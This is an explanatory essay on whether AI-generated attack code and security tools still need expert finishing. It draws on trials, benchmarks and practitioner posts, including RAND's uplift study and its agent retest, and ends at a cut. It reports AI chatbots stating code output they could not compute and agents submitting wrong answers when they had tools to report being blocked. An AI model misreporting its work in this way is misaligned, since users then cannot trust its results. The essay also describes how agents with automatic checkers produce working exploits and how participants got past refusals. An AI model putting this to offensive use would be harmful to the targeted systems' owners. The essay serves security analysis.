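# AI-generated cyber tools and missing expertise: the "last few percent" problem in security

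## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

AI models write attack code, software fixes and reports on security flaws, and much of it looks like an expert's work. The "last few percent" problem is the argument, made by many people who work in security, that this output still lacks a small part it needs to succeed, and that only an expert can notice and supply what is missing. If they are right, AI helps amateur criminals and amateur defenders less than its output suggests.

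In an invented example, the owner of a small firm, who has never worked in security, asks an AI model for a program that checks whether the office computers have a flaw she has read about. The model writes two hundred tidy, commented lines of code, which run without errors and print "safe" beside the name of every machine. But some of the machines were off that day, and the program prints "safe" whenever it gets no answer. Before running the program, a specialist would have asked how it handles machines that do not answer, but the owner does not know to ask, and nothing on her screen prompts her to.

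The argument joins three claims:

1. AI output on a security task resembles competent work (resemblance).
2. What the output lacks decides whether the task succeeds (decisiveness).
3. A user without expertise cannot see the missing part, or cannot supply it (blindness).

Each can be true without the others. Resemblance without decisiveness is common in bulk crime. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, a briefing for the Alan Turing Institute (Mercer and Watson, 2024), describes attackers who send crude malware (software written to harm or spy on the systems it runs on) to vast numbers of people and profit although few attempts succeed. A program that fails on most machines is good enough for them. Decisiveness can also occur without blindness, as when the office program crashes with an error message and its owner knows at once that she has no result. And a user may be unable to judge code that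 happens to be sound, in which case her ignorance does her no harm.

Blindness also covers two problems, not knowing whether a tool worked and not knowing why it failed. A person can see that a tool failed without knowing why. Much of the disagreement in 2026 is about whether software can now make one or both of these judgments for the user.

### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. One definition from NIST, the American standards agency, is broader and includes weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and controls, even those that someone might trigger by accident. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that makes use of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when someone first uses or finds it. A patch is a change to software meant to remove a vulnerability,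 though it may fail to do so.

The "last few percent" is the part of a security task that is still undone or wrong when the AI output already looks complete. Residual expertise is the knowledge and judgement that a person must add to make the output work reliably. A proof of concept is code that shows a technique can work but was not built for use against real targets. The work of turning one into a dependable tool is one place to look for the last few percent.

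In a penetration test, the owner of a system authorises an attack on it to find its weaknesses. A capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, sets hackers a goal and signals automatically when they have reached it. A cyber range is a simulated network for attack and defence exercises. It may include an active defender, a person or system that detects and responds to an attack while it happens. A checker is any test, automatic or human, of whether a result works. CTFs have a built-in checker, which the office owner lacked.

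A chatbot answers in text, so the person has to act on the answer, carry every result back and notice when something has failed. An agent runs commands, reads the results and continues by itself. It gets error messages directly and can try again, which removes much of the novice's trouble but not all of it. An agent that ran the office program would also read "safe" on every line, and would stop there unless something led it to test a machine that was off. Uplift is the gain in a person's performance from access to AI, measured against people without it. RAND, an American research institute, has since measured uplift in a randomised trial with attackers.

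### Early statements of the argument

In *Hacking with AI*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Hamin and Scott (2024) describe a small test of the idea. In June 2023 they asked four people to spend a week on online war games that teach the basics of penetration testing. Three had no coding experience and the fourth had three years. One set of games took place on a remote file system and the other on websites. For each level, the players used either ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, or Google Search and other web pages.

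On the easier levels, the chatbot gave players the command they needed faster than they could find it by searching. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024, web edition) describes the trouble players had with it on one of the hardest levels, where they had to recover a piece of text from the code that had scrambled it. ChatGPT often produced code that undid the steps in the wrong order. It also stated what a piece of code would output, although it could not run code, and the players disagreed about whether it was doing so. One of its answers was a reversed string with 25 of its 30 characters in the right place. The error was easy to miss because the beginning and end were correct. A player who trusted a wrong value of this kind followed a false path for more than an hour, which the player called a "tailspin", and afterwards described the chatbot's approachable manner as a "false comfort". Searching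 through contradictory web pages had been slower, but it had taught the player not to trust what turned up.

That string is a clear example of resemblance, decisiveness and blindness occurring together, but it is only one example. Four players are too few to show how often this happens, and a model that can run its own code doesn't have to guess at the output. Hamin and Scott allowed for this, writing that their assessment would change if generated code became much more often correct or if models gained real autonomy.

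Mercer and Watson came to a similar view in June 2024 after reviewing research and industry reports. They concluded that generative AI could not, by itself, create new malware that exploits unknown vulnerabilities and evades the best defences. They saw no noticeable rise in detections of novel malware since the public release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and they argued that sophisticated malware has to balance stealth, security and function, which takes foresight they thought the models lacked. People still had to check the output, and its quality depended on the expertise of whoever wrote the prompt, so on their account expertise was needed at both stages. Several players in the Atlantic Council experiment had made a similar point about prompting when they spoke of the need to find the right question.

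The briefing also explains well why resemblance misleads, using a point Mercer and Watson took from a programmer's online comment. Someone who copies code from a question-and-answer site knows that it answered another person's question, whereas a chatbot presents its code as the answer to the user's own question.

In 2025, Flores, Huq and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro tested whether people could "vibe-code" malware from the detailed analyses that such companies publish. (Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary words and letting a model write it.) In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, they gave Claude Opus 4 Trend Micro's published account of an espionage group's tools and had it write an imitation. The code resembled the original as far as the account described it, but it was not a working tool. They concluded that such code is a starting point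 that someone with technical skill has to finish.

They do not record what was missing or how long an expert would have needed, so this is a judgement rather than a measurement. They also found that more detailed accounts produced more accurate code, so some of the gap was information that the company had chosen not to publish. If that information leaks, it can help a novice who lacks facts, but not one who lacks judgement. The same article warns that people who cannot program can now build "somewhat functional" code, and calls them "prompt kiddies".

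### What "percent" measures

None of these early statements put a number on the gap. Later ones do, and the number can mean several things. It may be the share of steps completed. If an intrusion takes twenty steps and AI completes nineteen, the work is 95 percent done, but the intruder may still have nothing. It may be the share of tests passed. A patch can pass 98 checks out of 100 and still fail to stop the attack it was written for. Similarly, the 30-character string had 83 percent of its characters right but was useless as an answer. The number may also be the share of attempts that succeed. A tool that succeeds against 95 targets in 100 is formidable, and its user has little reason to care about the other five.

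Measured success rates also require careful interpretation. DFRLab cites a 2023 evaluation in which an agent built on GPT-4, the strongest of 27 models, succeeded in 42 percent of attempts at command-line tasks and 29 percent of attempts at web-browsing tasks. Hamin and Scott thought these rates might be enough for gathering information about a target, where failure has little consequence, but not for a whole attack. Another team reported in April 2024 that GPT-4 agents had exploited 87 percent of the vulnerabilities in its test. Mercer and Watson doubted what this figure showed, because the agents could search the web and later work had found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities. A human expert may already have done the difficult part and posted it online.

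The round numbers practitioners quote are even less precise. In the 2026 Bishop Fox blog post *AI Finds Vulnerabilities. Security Experts Find Impact*, a consultant describes using AI to review the source code of a web application spread over roughly 30 repositories. The consultant says AI got "roughly 80%" of the way, with the real security work in the final 20%, but measures neither share. The 80% refers to reading and tracing unfamiliar code, some of which took minutes instead of days, and the 20% to deciding which suspected flaws were real and how much harm they could do.

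At one point the model used the correct technical terms to explain an erratic test result, but its explanation required a web browser to react to traffic it never received. The consultant knew this was impossible and looked elsewhere, whereas a novice might well have believed it. But the post gives weaker support to the claim that human expertise is decisive than its framing suggests. AI had quickly found both of the main vulnerabilities, and the consultant considered one of them a legitimate finding as it stood. The human work made the findings more serious rather than turning a failure into a success.

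Louis Nyffenegger, the founder of a company that teaches penetration testing, gives the same figure in a post for PentesterLab (2026). He writes that automating the first "say, 80%" of a test may be fairly easy, but that each further percentage point is harder than the one before because the remaining work involves more ambiguity, odd behaviour and missing context. His main interest is commercial, and he concludes that a start-up selling fully automatic testing has to close this gap, while a small consultancy can leave the remaining work to the testers it already employs and still be much better off.

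Bishop Fox sells testing by humans, and PentesterLab sells training to testers. *The Cartographer's Advantage*, from the testing firm NCC Group, compares models and other abstractions to a street map of Amsterdam, which shows the canals and bridges but not which cobblestones are slippery when wet. SANS, a training organisation, holds that prompting does not replace judgement. All four organisations know the work first-hand, but their percentages are impressions, and they would all lose business if AI tools could handle the last few percent.

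### Schneier's objection: ability without skill

The security technologist Bruce Schneier makes the main case on the other side in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, an essay he wrote for *The Guardian* and reposted on his blog, Schneier on Security, on July 8, 2026. He argues that skill and ability were the same thing for most of history, because whoever could do something had learned how, and that computers separated them. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The claim involved some bravado, but that kind of hacking did take skill. "Script kiddies" had almost no skill. They ran tools that other people had written and caused damage despite understanding little of what the tools did. As the tools improved and spread, the number of possible attackers grew.

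Schneier argues that AI widens this gap faster than anything before it. He writes that most current systems, not only the leading ones, can carry out cyberattacks with minimal prompting, though they all "do better in the hands of skilled attackers". In his view, residual expertise is still useful, but lacking it doesn't prevent people from carrying out attacks.

This worries him because long training in medicine or engineering also instils a moral code, which is why murderous doctors are rare. People who get the ability without the training are not bound by a profession's norms. He does not expect restrictions on the models to hold for long, because freely available models will circulate without them. Developers also cannot remove the dangerous knowledge, because finding a flaw takes the same knowledge whether the aim is to fix it or to attack. He expects a more volatile world and wants defenders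 to use AI as well.

Some of his readers objected in the comments. One thought the real problem was the huge number of badly managed machines online, whoever attacks them. Another argued that even ten billion times as many script kiddies would change nothing, since a defence that stops one of them stops them all. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter, came closest to the last few percent argument. He said that libraries already hold good information about poisons, but most people cannot get "from page to poisoning".

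The script kiddie is a less exact precedent than Schneier makes it. Script kiddies ran finished tools that a skilled person had written, tested against real systems and corrected, so they relied on that person's expertise. Code that a chatbot has just written for a novice has not been tested or corrected in this way. The precedent still applies if someone else finishes the tool, and AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* relays the finding that underground marketplaces now sell pre-packaged AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires. It also applies if an agent can finish the tool itself by running its work against a checker until it succeeds.

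Data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lend Schneier some support. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted the company's investigations of malicious users over the past year by attack technique. They question whether technical sophistication is still a good guide to the risk an attacker poses. According to ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar*, the least skilled attackers in the data used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The difference is small, but these counts do not show how many of the techniques worked.

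## Why a nearly correct result can still fail in security

A translation with 95 percent of its words right is usually good enough to read. In security, an error of the same size can make the whole result worthless. Some of the reasons come from the way errors compound over long tasks, and others from having an opponent or from the difficulty of telling whether a system is safe. The numbers in the calculations below are invented unless a source is named.

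### Chains of steps

Suppose an intrusion takes 20 steps, all of which have to succeed, and each succeeds 95 percent of the time regardless of the others. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. So a tool can look nearly perfect to someone who watches any single step and still fail in most full attempts. At 99 percent per step, the chance of full success rises to about 82 percent.

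By the same arithmetic, the gap can close quickly. If each step succeeds with probability p, a model has an even chance of finishing a chain of ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is between 13 and 14 steps at 95 percent, 69 at 99 percent and about 690 at 99.9 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that, for AI models in general, once single steps are fairly reliable, a small improvement in them greatly lengthens the tasks a model can complete. A finding that AI can't carry out a long attack may therefore go out of date after a modest improvement in the model.

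Both calculations assume that steps fail independently and that nobody corrects mistakes. Real agents sometimes do better than these assumptions predict and sometimes worse. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked tasks, in which an agent had to send requests to simulated web services for ordinary business purposes, not attacks. One model passed 94.9 percent of the single tasks, which predicts a 35 percent pass rate on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7 percent of those chains. Part of the difference arose because the grading covered only the end of each chain and the earlier steps that the end depended on. The rest probably arose because a model that can handle the start of a chain can usually handle what follows.

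Mistakes can also make later steps harder. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents repaired a series of bugs in the same software project. They fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when each repair began from correct code, but only 36.5 percent when they built on their own earlier changes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent a useful baseline rather than a law. It finds that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers cannot yet predict which will happen. A novice may therefore see a tool work several times and have no warning before it fails.

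Wan and colleagues report a result that closely resembles the "last few percent" problem. They examined the failed 20-task chains, excluding those that no model completed. In 77 percent of these failures, the agent did all the work correctly but returned a wrong or incomplete answer. But nearly all of these cases came from two of the simulated settings, so the cause may lie in those particular tasks.

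### Retries and checkers

Failure matters less to someone who can try again. If a full attempt succeeds 36 percent of the time and a perfect checker recognises success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts works is 1 − 0.64¹⁰, or about 99 percent. The person running the attempts doesn't have to understand any of them. Checking each step separately is more efficient. If each failed step in the 20-step chain can be retried once, each step succeeds 99.75 percent of the time and the whole chain succeeds 95 percent of the time.

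A checker can therefore replace expertise, but a user without a checker still needs it. Three or four of the programs from the same ten attempts probably work, but she can't tell which, so her chance of picking a good one is still 36 percent.

Most real checkers are fallible, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for how far they can take a user. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that the checker accepts a correct result, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the user takes any result the checker accepts, the chance that it is correct can never exceed

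tp / (tp + f(1 − p)),

however many attempts she pays for. Take a checker that accepts every correct result and one wrong result in ten. If attempts succeed 36 percent of the time, the ceiling is 85 percent. If they succeed 5 percent of the time, it is 34 percent, so most of the results that pass the check are wrong. The same checker misleads its user more as the task gets harder, which is also when a novice most needs it.

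Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) concluded in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, a weak model cannot match a sufficiently strong one, however many times it retries. In their experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Beyond that point, the harm from accepted wrong answers outweighed the benefit of additional correct ones.

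Repeated attempts also tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar describes a small model that solved the average problem in a set of mathematics questions 27 percent of the time. Ten tries per problem would solve 96 percent of them if all were equally hard, but the measured rates give 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. Retrying helps when a model fails by chance, but does little when it lacks the ability. A second AI model is also an unreliable checker of the first. In another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. If a novice asks another chatbot to review her program, it may repeat the first one's mistake.

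### Opponents

An average score is a fair guide to safety when the remaining errors turn up at random, but an attacker searches for them. A defence that removes 98 of 100 flaws scores 98 percent, yet an attacker needs only one of the two that remain.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. The attacker can test for 1,000 hours a year and the defender for 10 million. By Anderson's calculation, after a year the attacker has found one bug and the defender 100,000, but the defender has only a 10 percent chance of having found the attacker's bug. His inputs actually give 10,000 bugs and 1 percent, which strengthens his point. Anderson suggested that a single change might remove a whole class of flaws, or that the part of the system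 on which security depends might be made small enough for the defender to find every bug in it.

Anderson's calculation also depends on different testers finding different bugs. If both sides run the same AI model, they may well find the same ones, and a defender who runs it first removes much of what the attacker would have found. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) offers some evidence on the value of going first. Project Glasswing gave a small group of large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. Those firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number they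 exploited did not change. The defenders evidently reached many flaws before attackers did, but these figures show no sign that attackers ran short of flaws to use.

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on AI capabilities, notes that although one flaw is enough for an attacker, an attack usually takes several actions, and the defender may detect any of them. If each of 20 actions carries a 5 percent risk of detection, the attacker gets through all of them unnoticed 36 percent of the time, by the same arithmetic as before. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended live systems. When a defence counted only if it also kept the service running, the success rates of attackers and defenders did not differ significantly. That doesn't prove the two sides equal, but it does show that attackers don't automatically have an advantage.

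### False alarms

Defenders also have to deal with many false alarms, because flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small, separate pieces of code), 10 of which contain a flaw, and a tool detects 90 percent of the flaws but wrongly flags 2 percent of the sound functions. It will produce 9 true reports and about 200 false ones, so only about 4 percent of its warnings are real. Sorting them takes much the same skill as judging a function without the tool, and a user who lacks that skill can't tell which warnings are real.

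*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about systems that watch a network for intruders. It describes a hypothetical small installation that produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion but also flags one in 100,000 harmless records, only two thirds of its alarms are real. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2 percent of alarms are real, and Axelsson thought nobody would react to them at that rate. A detector that never gave an alarm there would still be right about 99.998 percent of the records.

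Later measurements suggest that the problem is real but varies widely between tools. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-based and traditional tools on 24 software projects and examined 6,442 of their warnings. Across both kinds of tool, 5,896 of those warnings, or about 92 percent, were classed as false. In the best results, 9 percent of warnings were false for C and C++ programs and 32 percent for Java programs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, wrote in 2026 that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. Most of these reports contain hedges such as "possibly", and each takes human attention to dismiss. The company saw a clear improvement with Mythos Preview.

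A good checker can remove almost all of this work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in the Firefox browser. The model reported 112 bugs, and all of them were real. The team had concentrated on a class of flaw for which standard software can check whether a reported case is real.

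### Function is visible and security is not

Ordinary tests check whether a program does what it should, but security depends on whether anyone can make it do something it shouldn't. No finite list of tests covers every way of trying. For example, a login page that lets in everybody would pass a test that only tries the right password. A careful tester will also try a wrong password, but there are always more inputs that she hasn't thought of. An agent that revises its code until every test passes can therefore produce a program that works but is unsafe, and AI-written patches have failed in this way.

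The same difficulty affects markets. Anderson and Moore, writing on the economics of security, observe that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers get no reward for strengthening their code. An insecure program may also show no sign of trouble. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Even experts had overlooked it. Experts still have an advantage over novices because they know that a passed test proves little, and they know where else to look.

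Formal verification can close part of the gap. It uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property in every case the proof covers, and software can check the proof for the user. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) describes such proofs for operating systems and compilers, along with early attempts to have AI help write them. The user still has to decide which properties matter, because the software will also accept a valid proof of the wrong property.

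### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their work but haven't written down. In security, much of it is specific to one organization's systems. An administrator may know that an old server must not restart on payday, or that a suspicious connection at three every morning is only the backup. A model can't learn these facts from public text. An agent working inside the network might discover some of them, and the administrator could write others down, so the model often lacks information rather than skill.

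Ning Zhang, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, said in a 2026 interview with the university that defenders usually have the advantage. Security teams have direct access to their own systems and code, while attackers often have to work from outside and spend time and money getting past every barrier. He also thought that people were still needed to "connect the dots".

Knowing when to stop is harder to write down. An experienced tester abandons an approach, asks a colleague or admits that a result is unreliable, often before she can say what is wrong. Wan and colleagues gave their agents one tool to ask for clarification and another to report that they were blocked. In the 219 failed 20-task chains discussed above, agents used these tools only seven times. In the other cases they submitted an answer that failed the check. Such an answer could do much more harm on a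 hospital's network than in a benchmark, where it only loses one mark.

### Heelan's two conditions and Ptacek's argument

If a checker can stand in for expertise, the last few percent should matter least in tasks that have a good one. The security researcher Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, set out a version of this idea in January 2026. He calls a security task "industrialised" when the limit on what a group can achieve is the number of tokens it can pay for (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and no longer the number of hackers it employs. He gives two conditions:

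1. An agent can search the space of possible solutions. It needs an environment to work in, suitable tools and enough ability to make sensible decisions, so that more spending covers more of the space without human help.
2. The agent can verify its solution with a checker that is accurate, fast and automatic.

Heelan considers exploit development the ideal case, because the checker only has to test whether the user can now do what the program should have prevented. In his own experiment, agents wrote working exploits for a real but fairly small program, which convinced him that this kind of work is close to industrialisation.

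Thomas Ptacek, a veteran vulnerability researcher, goes further in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, which he and Erin Ptacek posted on March 30, 2026. He argues that nobody could design a better problem for an AI agent. A leading model has already absorbed vast amounts of source code and every documented class of bug. Finding a vulnerability largely means matching those patterns and working out whether an attacker can reach the flaw, which is a search problem. An exploit then either works or fails, and an agent will keep searching for as long as someone pays for it. As recently as 2021, Rapid7's *Why the Robot Hackers Aren't Here (Yet)* had suggested that AI might just not be good at finding bugs. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition*, agreed with Ptacek but felt the post had left out another major development.

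Ptacek reports a conversation with Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who has one run of a model write a report on a possible flaw and another run verify it. Almost all the reports that pass both steps are good, according to Ptacek. This need not conflict with Iyengar's finding that AI judges tend to share the same mistakes, because those judges were giving opinions on written answers, whereas an agent that can run the program can test the report.

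Ptacek writes that researchers have spent 20 percent of their time on computer science and 80 percent on "giant, time-consuming jigsaw puzzles", and that everybody now has a machine that solves them. Bishop Fox used the same unmeasured split to argue that the last 20 percent is decisive. Ptacek disagrees, saying that most exploit development is not new science and that the findings with the greatest impact in his own career tended to be the boring ones. If so, lacking the last 20 percent of deep expertise will often not matter. He adds that a shortage of expert attention used to protect unglamorous targets, such as routers and printers, because the best researchers concentrated on browsers and phones.

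Ptacek also reports objections from two colleagues. One colleague expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult even after flaws became easy to find, but Ptacek regards each further layer as the same problem again. The arithmetic of chains supports Ptacek if the agent can tell when it has passed each layer, because it can then retry one layer at a time, and supports his colleague if it can't. The other colleague agreed that agents would find working zero-days in nearly everything, but by using well-documented ideas, and said that much technique has never been written down. Ptacek accepts that this leaves room for people at the very top of the field. It does little to protect an ordinary company, which an attacker can probably break into with documented methods.

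Carlini and colleagues give a direct example of a checker substituting for expertise. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning, though they were still engineers at the company that built the model. Building the environment and the checker, as Heelan did for his experiment, also takes expertise. Once these are built, however, people without that expertise can use them, much as script kiddies used finished tools.

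### Security tasks without a good checker

Exploit development meets the second condition unusually well. For other security tasks, an automatic check may verify only part of the result.

| Task | What an automatic check can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit for a copy of a program | Whether it works on the copy | Whether the real target has the same setup |
| Finding a flaw that crashes a program | Whether the crash is real | How much harm the flaw could do |
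| Finding a flaw that leaves the program working | Whether it breaks a rule that someone has stated | Whether unusual behaviour is a flaw or a feature |
| Writing a patch | Whether the known exploit now fails and the tests pass | Whether a variation of the exploit still works |
| Staying unnoticed in a network | Very little | Whether the defender is watching quietly |
| Declaring a network free of intruders | Whether known signs of intrusion are absent | Whether an intruder left signs nobody knows |

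The second and third rows explain a choice that Anthropic described in February 2026. Its researchers looked for flaws that tend to crash a program because these are relatively easy to confirm, whereas a program with a logic error keeps running. Results from such a search show what AI achieves where checking is easy, and may overstate how well it does where checking is harder.

A model can judge well even when no automatic tool can check its judgement. No tool can measure how serious a flaw is, so Anthropic hired professionals to review the reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports and were within one level of it in 98 percent. The reviewers were working for the model's developer, but the result suggests that judging a flaw's importance isn't a purely human skill.

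The last two rows are harder to overcome because silence is ambiguous. An intruder who sees no reaction may have escaped notice, or a defender may be watching to learn more. A defender who sees no alarm may have had no intruder, or may have missed a skilled one. A stronger model can make a better guess, but neither side gets feedback that an agent could use to keep trying until it succeeds.

Heelan points out that an agent can develop an exploit on its own copy of a program and use it once it is finished, but other parts of an intrusion, such as moving through a network and keeping access to it, involve some searching in the real environment, where one wrong action may end the search permanently. He compares this with the work of engineers who keep large online services running, who can also make mistakes that no retry will undo, such as deleting the main database. If companies begin to sell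 agents that fully automate that job, he would take it as a sign that the same models can operate inside a victim's network.

### What failure costs

Whether the last few percent matters therefore depends partly on how serious a failure would be. An opportunistic attacker, such as a sender of bulk malware, loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, and a crude tool that works on 1 percent of 10,000 targets still yields 100 victims. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* points out that attackers can also rerun or adjust a failed attempt with minimal consequences.

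A stealthy attacker must breach one particular target without being noticed. Suppose that each attempt has a 36 percent chance of success, and that each failure has a 20 percent chance of alerting the defender, who then shuts the attacker out permanently. Even with no other limit on attempts, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 74 percent, compared with 99 percent for ten attempts that carry no risk of detection. If half of all failures alert the defender, the chance of success falls to 53 percent. This attacker would benefit greatly from an expert who fails less often or whose failures are less likely to be noticed, and has no reliable checker to replace that expert.

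For defenders, a missed attack leaves the intruder free to continue, and a false alarm may block legitimate work. If an automatic tool makes the right decision on 99 percent of 1,000 healthy machines, it still disrupts ten of them. Fixes also need testing before they go onto systems that people depend on, and *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* cites an average of 471 days for hospitals to deploy them. Attackers can use AI tools without assurance of their quality, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the lack of standard methods for such assurance makes it difficult for defenders to adopt the tools in critical sectors.

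Wan and colleagues' benchmark suggests how large this difference can be. They ran every task five times. The 19 models scored between 85 and 92 percent when one success was enough, but between 42 and 86 percent when all five runs had to succeed. A weak model may therefore be nearly as useful as the best one to an opportunist who can retry for free. A defender who needs the same result every time has good reason to pay for the best model and may still find it unreliable.

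Some defensive work leaves more room for mistakes. A company that searches for flaws in a copy of its own code can run its agents all night, and a failed attempt does it as little harm as it would do an opportunistic attacker. Mistakes become harmful again when the company installs the fix on machines that people are using.

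## A randomised trial of attackers with AI, and the retest with agents

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, commissioned RAND to test whether people below expert level can complete a cyberattack with a chatbot's help. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial, which assigned participants at random to work with or without AI. If the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the AI is the likely cause.

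The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and had 157 participants, half with AI and half without. Participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. The AI group used leading 2025 models as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They included three "attack chains", each a complete attack split into successive questions, and participants had up to eight hours.

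AI did little to help people complete whole chains. On the easiest chain, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it, and the difference for technical participants was 5 points. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The gains in completion rates were generally not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they compare only the people who finished. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, but it doesn't ensure that the finishers in each group are similar. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, those novices were probably slow, and the comparison would understate how much time AI saved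 everyone else.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them. Of these, 40 percent (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured chatbots with their safeguards in place. Criminals using public products also face safeguards, but the trial may understate how much an unrestricted model would help them.

### Onboarding and execution

Novices gained most on the first questions of the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI got people started on the attack by giving them some basic skills or the motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance on every task. They therefore advise companies to prepare for attackers who give up less easily, in addition to patching known vulnerabilities.

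The help seems to fade before the attack is complete, which fits the "last few percent" argument, but much of the same pattern could appear even if AI helped at every step. Suppose that AI raises the share of people who pass the first question from 40 to 60 percent, and the pass rate on each later question, among those who reach it, from 50 to 55 percent. The gap between the groups would shrink from 20 points after the first question to 8 points after the third (18 percent against 10). With 78 people in each group, the trial would by then be comparing about 14 people with 8, far too few to detect a modest gain in execution.

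### What a trial of this size can exclude

A non-significant result doesn't show that AI has no effect. Suppose the trial had 39 novices in each group, and 48 percent of those with AI and 30 percent of those without it finished the easiest chain. Only the 18-point gap comes from RAND; the other figures are assumed. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, would run from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39. AI might then do anything from nothing for novices on this chain to more than doubling their chance of finishing. A trial would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points.

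The comparison between skill tiers is even weaker. If the technical tier was about as large, the 13-point difference between the two gains has a margin of error of about ±30 points. Aguirre and colleagues rightly call the evidence that novices gain more "limited". Studies that compare experts with novices provide better evidence on that question.

The trial can rule out very large effects. Under the same assumptions, it would almost certainly have detected a chatbot that raised novices' success rate from 30 to 80 percent. On the harder chains, RAND reports that nearly all failed. Even if none of 78 people with AI had finished, the true success rate could be almost 4 percent, and since not quite all failed, the limit is probably a little higher. That rate would be of little use to one person with one target, but it could matter if thousands of people tried.

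A biology trial of similar size left a wide range of possible effects. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* tested novices on laboratory tasks with either AI or the internet alone. The AI group had higher completion rates on four of the five tasks, but overall success rates did not differ significantly. Active Site estimated that AI multiplied the average novice's success by between 0.69 and 2.4, which is compatible with AI making novices anywhere from almost a third less successful to more than twice as successful.

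### The same challenges, given to agents

RAND published a retest in June 2026, a month after the trial. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer, using the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and model fees for all the challenges totalled less than US$20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and a person had to step in only when a process hung.

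These included the chains that almost nobody had finished in eight hours with a 2025 chatbot. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that attacks of this kind are now open to anyone who can install Claude Code. They accept that some people will find the installation daunting, but note that a chatbot can help with it. They also say that Claude Code can write and run attack scripts on demand. At least for targets like these, this largely answers the objection that Schneier's script kiddies relied on tools someone else had finished.

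However, RAND's own researchers, not novices, ran the retest. They knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could recognise a hung process. A novice might have waited an hour at a frozen screen, or might have asked a chatbot what was wrong. The prompts were simple, so many novices would probably have succeeded, but only a test with novices could show how many.

One solved challenge also shows that an agent can succeed, but not how often. This matters less to an attacker, because at these prices she could repeat a failed run many times, and she would know to stop once a run produced the flag.

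In one case, a model used progress that an earlier, different model had left on the target, which made the run easier, faster and cheaper than one on an untouched system. Sperisen and colleagues therefore warn that if a company has only partly cleaned up after a break-in, the next agent may get in faster and more cheaply, and investigators may find it harder to tell who did what.

### Model, agent or human

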